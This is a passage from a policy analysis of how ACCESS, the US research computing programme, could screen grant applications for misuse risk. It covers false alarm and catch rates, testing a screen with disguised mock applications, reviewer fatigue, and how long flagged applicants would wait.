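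Under a badly chosen rule, the number of projects needing review could grow much faster than the programme. ACCESS reports a 900% increase in AI-related project activity since September 2022. If the number of AI projects has grown at a similar rate, a rule that flagged all of them would now send reviewers many times more projects than it would have in 2022, and most would be ordinary research.

### Testing a screen before relying on it

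The false alarm rate is fairly easy to measure. ACCESS publishes the abstracts of approved projects, so its staff could run a proposed screen on a few thousand of them and count how many it flagged. Nearly all of those projects are presumably harmless, so the flag rate would be close to the false alarm rate.

The catch rate is harder to measure because a programme may have no known dangerous applications to test the screen on. It could ask specialists to write some, mix them with real applications, and count how many the screen flags. If the screen caught nine out of 30, the estimated catch rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 50%. Even the low end would exceed the 10% needed to break even when the screening cost and the flag rate are both 5%.

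Such a test could still give a misleading answer. Specialists might write test applications that resemble one another or contain obvious warning signs, while someone planning serious harm might copy the abstract of a real medical project. The programme could ask one group to write the test applications and another to disguise them, and report the catch rates before and after disguise separately. It should test the full reviews this way too. If the screen flags 30% of the test applications but reviewers clear half of those, the combined catch rate is 15%.

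Reviewers may also become less attentive. If five of the 12,564 smaller grants were dangerous, the screen would flag one or two of them along with 628 harmless ones. A reviewer could work for years without seeing a real case, and people who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may dismiss the next one too quickly. Adding a few test applications each year would show whether this was happening.

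### How long applicants would wait

XSEDE's timetable, like the Maximize timetable today, left time for a risk review of large requests. In the winter round, a risk reviewer could have read the proposals in February, at the same time as the panel. Starting after the panel met in early March would have avoided reviewing requests the panel rejected, and still left about a month before the projects began. Waiting would save ACCESS little time, because it seems to have approved nearly all the Maximize proposals in that 2024 round.

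ACCESS decides most smaller requests within two weeks. An automatic screen would hardly affect applicants it didn't flag. At XSEDE's scale, a 5% false alarm rate would hold up about 114 harmless projects a year. If each waited two more weeks, the average delay across all small projects would be less than a day, but those 114 would wait about twice as long as usual. For a teacher who needed computing time for a 15-week course, the extra two weeks would be more than an eighth of the course.

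A programme that tracked only averages could overlook this. In *From Vision to Evaluation*, Hart, Deems and Herriott (2024) describe how ACCESS measures its performance, including through a composite measure called "ecosystem access time". To see how a screen affected applicants, ACCESS would have to report the waiting time of flagged projects separately.

The wait also depends on how busy the reviewers are. In a simple model of a queue, where one reviewer takes cases in order and they arrive at random, the average time from flag to decision is

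time per review / (1 − fraction of time busy)

If a review takes half a working day, applicants wait one working day on average when the reviewer is busy half the time, and five when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. A programme that hired just enough people to handle the expected number of flags would save on salaries but make applicants wait much longer. The delays would probably be worst at the start of term, when requests for courses arrive together.

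The wait for review would be less disruptive if flagged projects could begin with a small part of their grant. XSEDE allowed applicants for large grants to use up to 10% of the time they had requested before the official start date. ACCESS could do something similar for an Explore project by releasing 20,000 of its first 200,000 credits while a reviewer looked at the application. This would let a student install software and run some tests. The programme would have to withhold even this amount if the reviewer suspected a kind of harm that needed very little computing.
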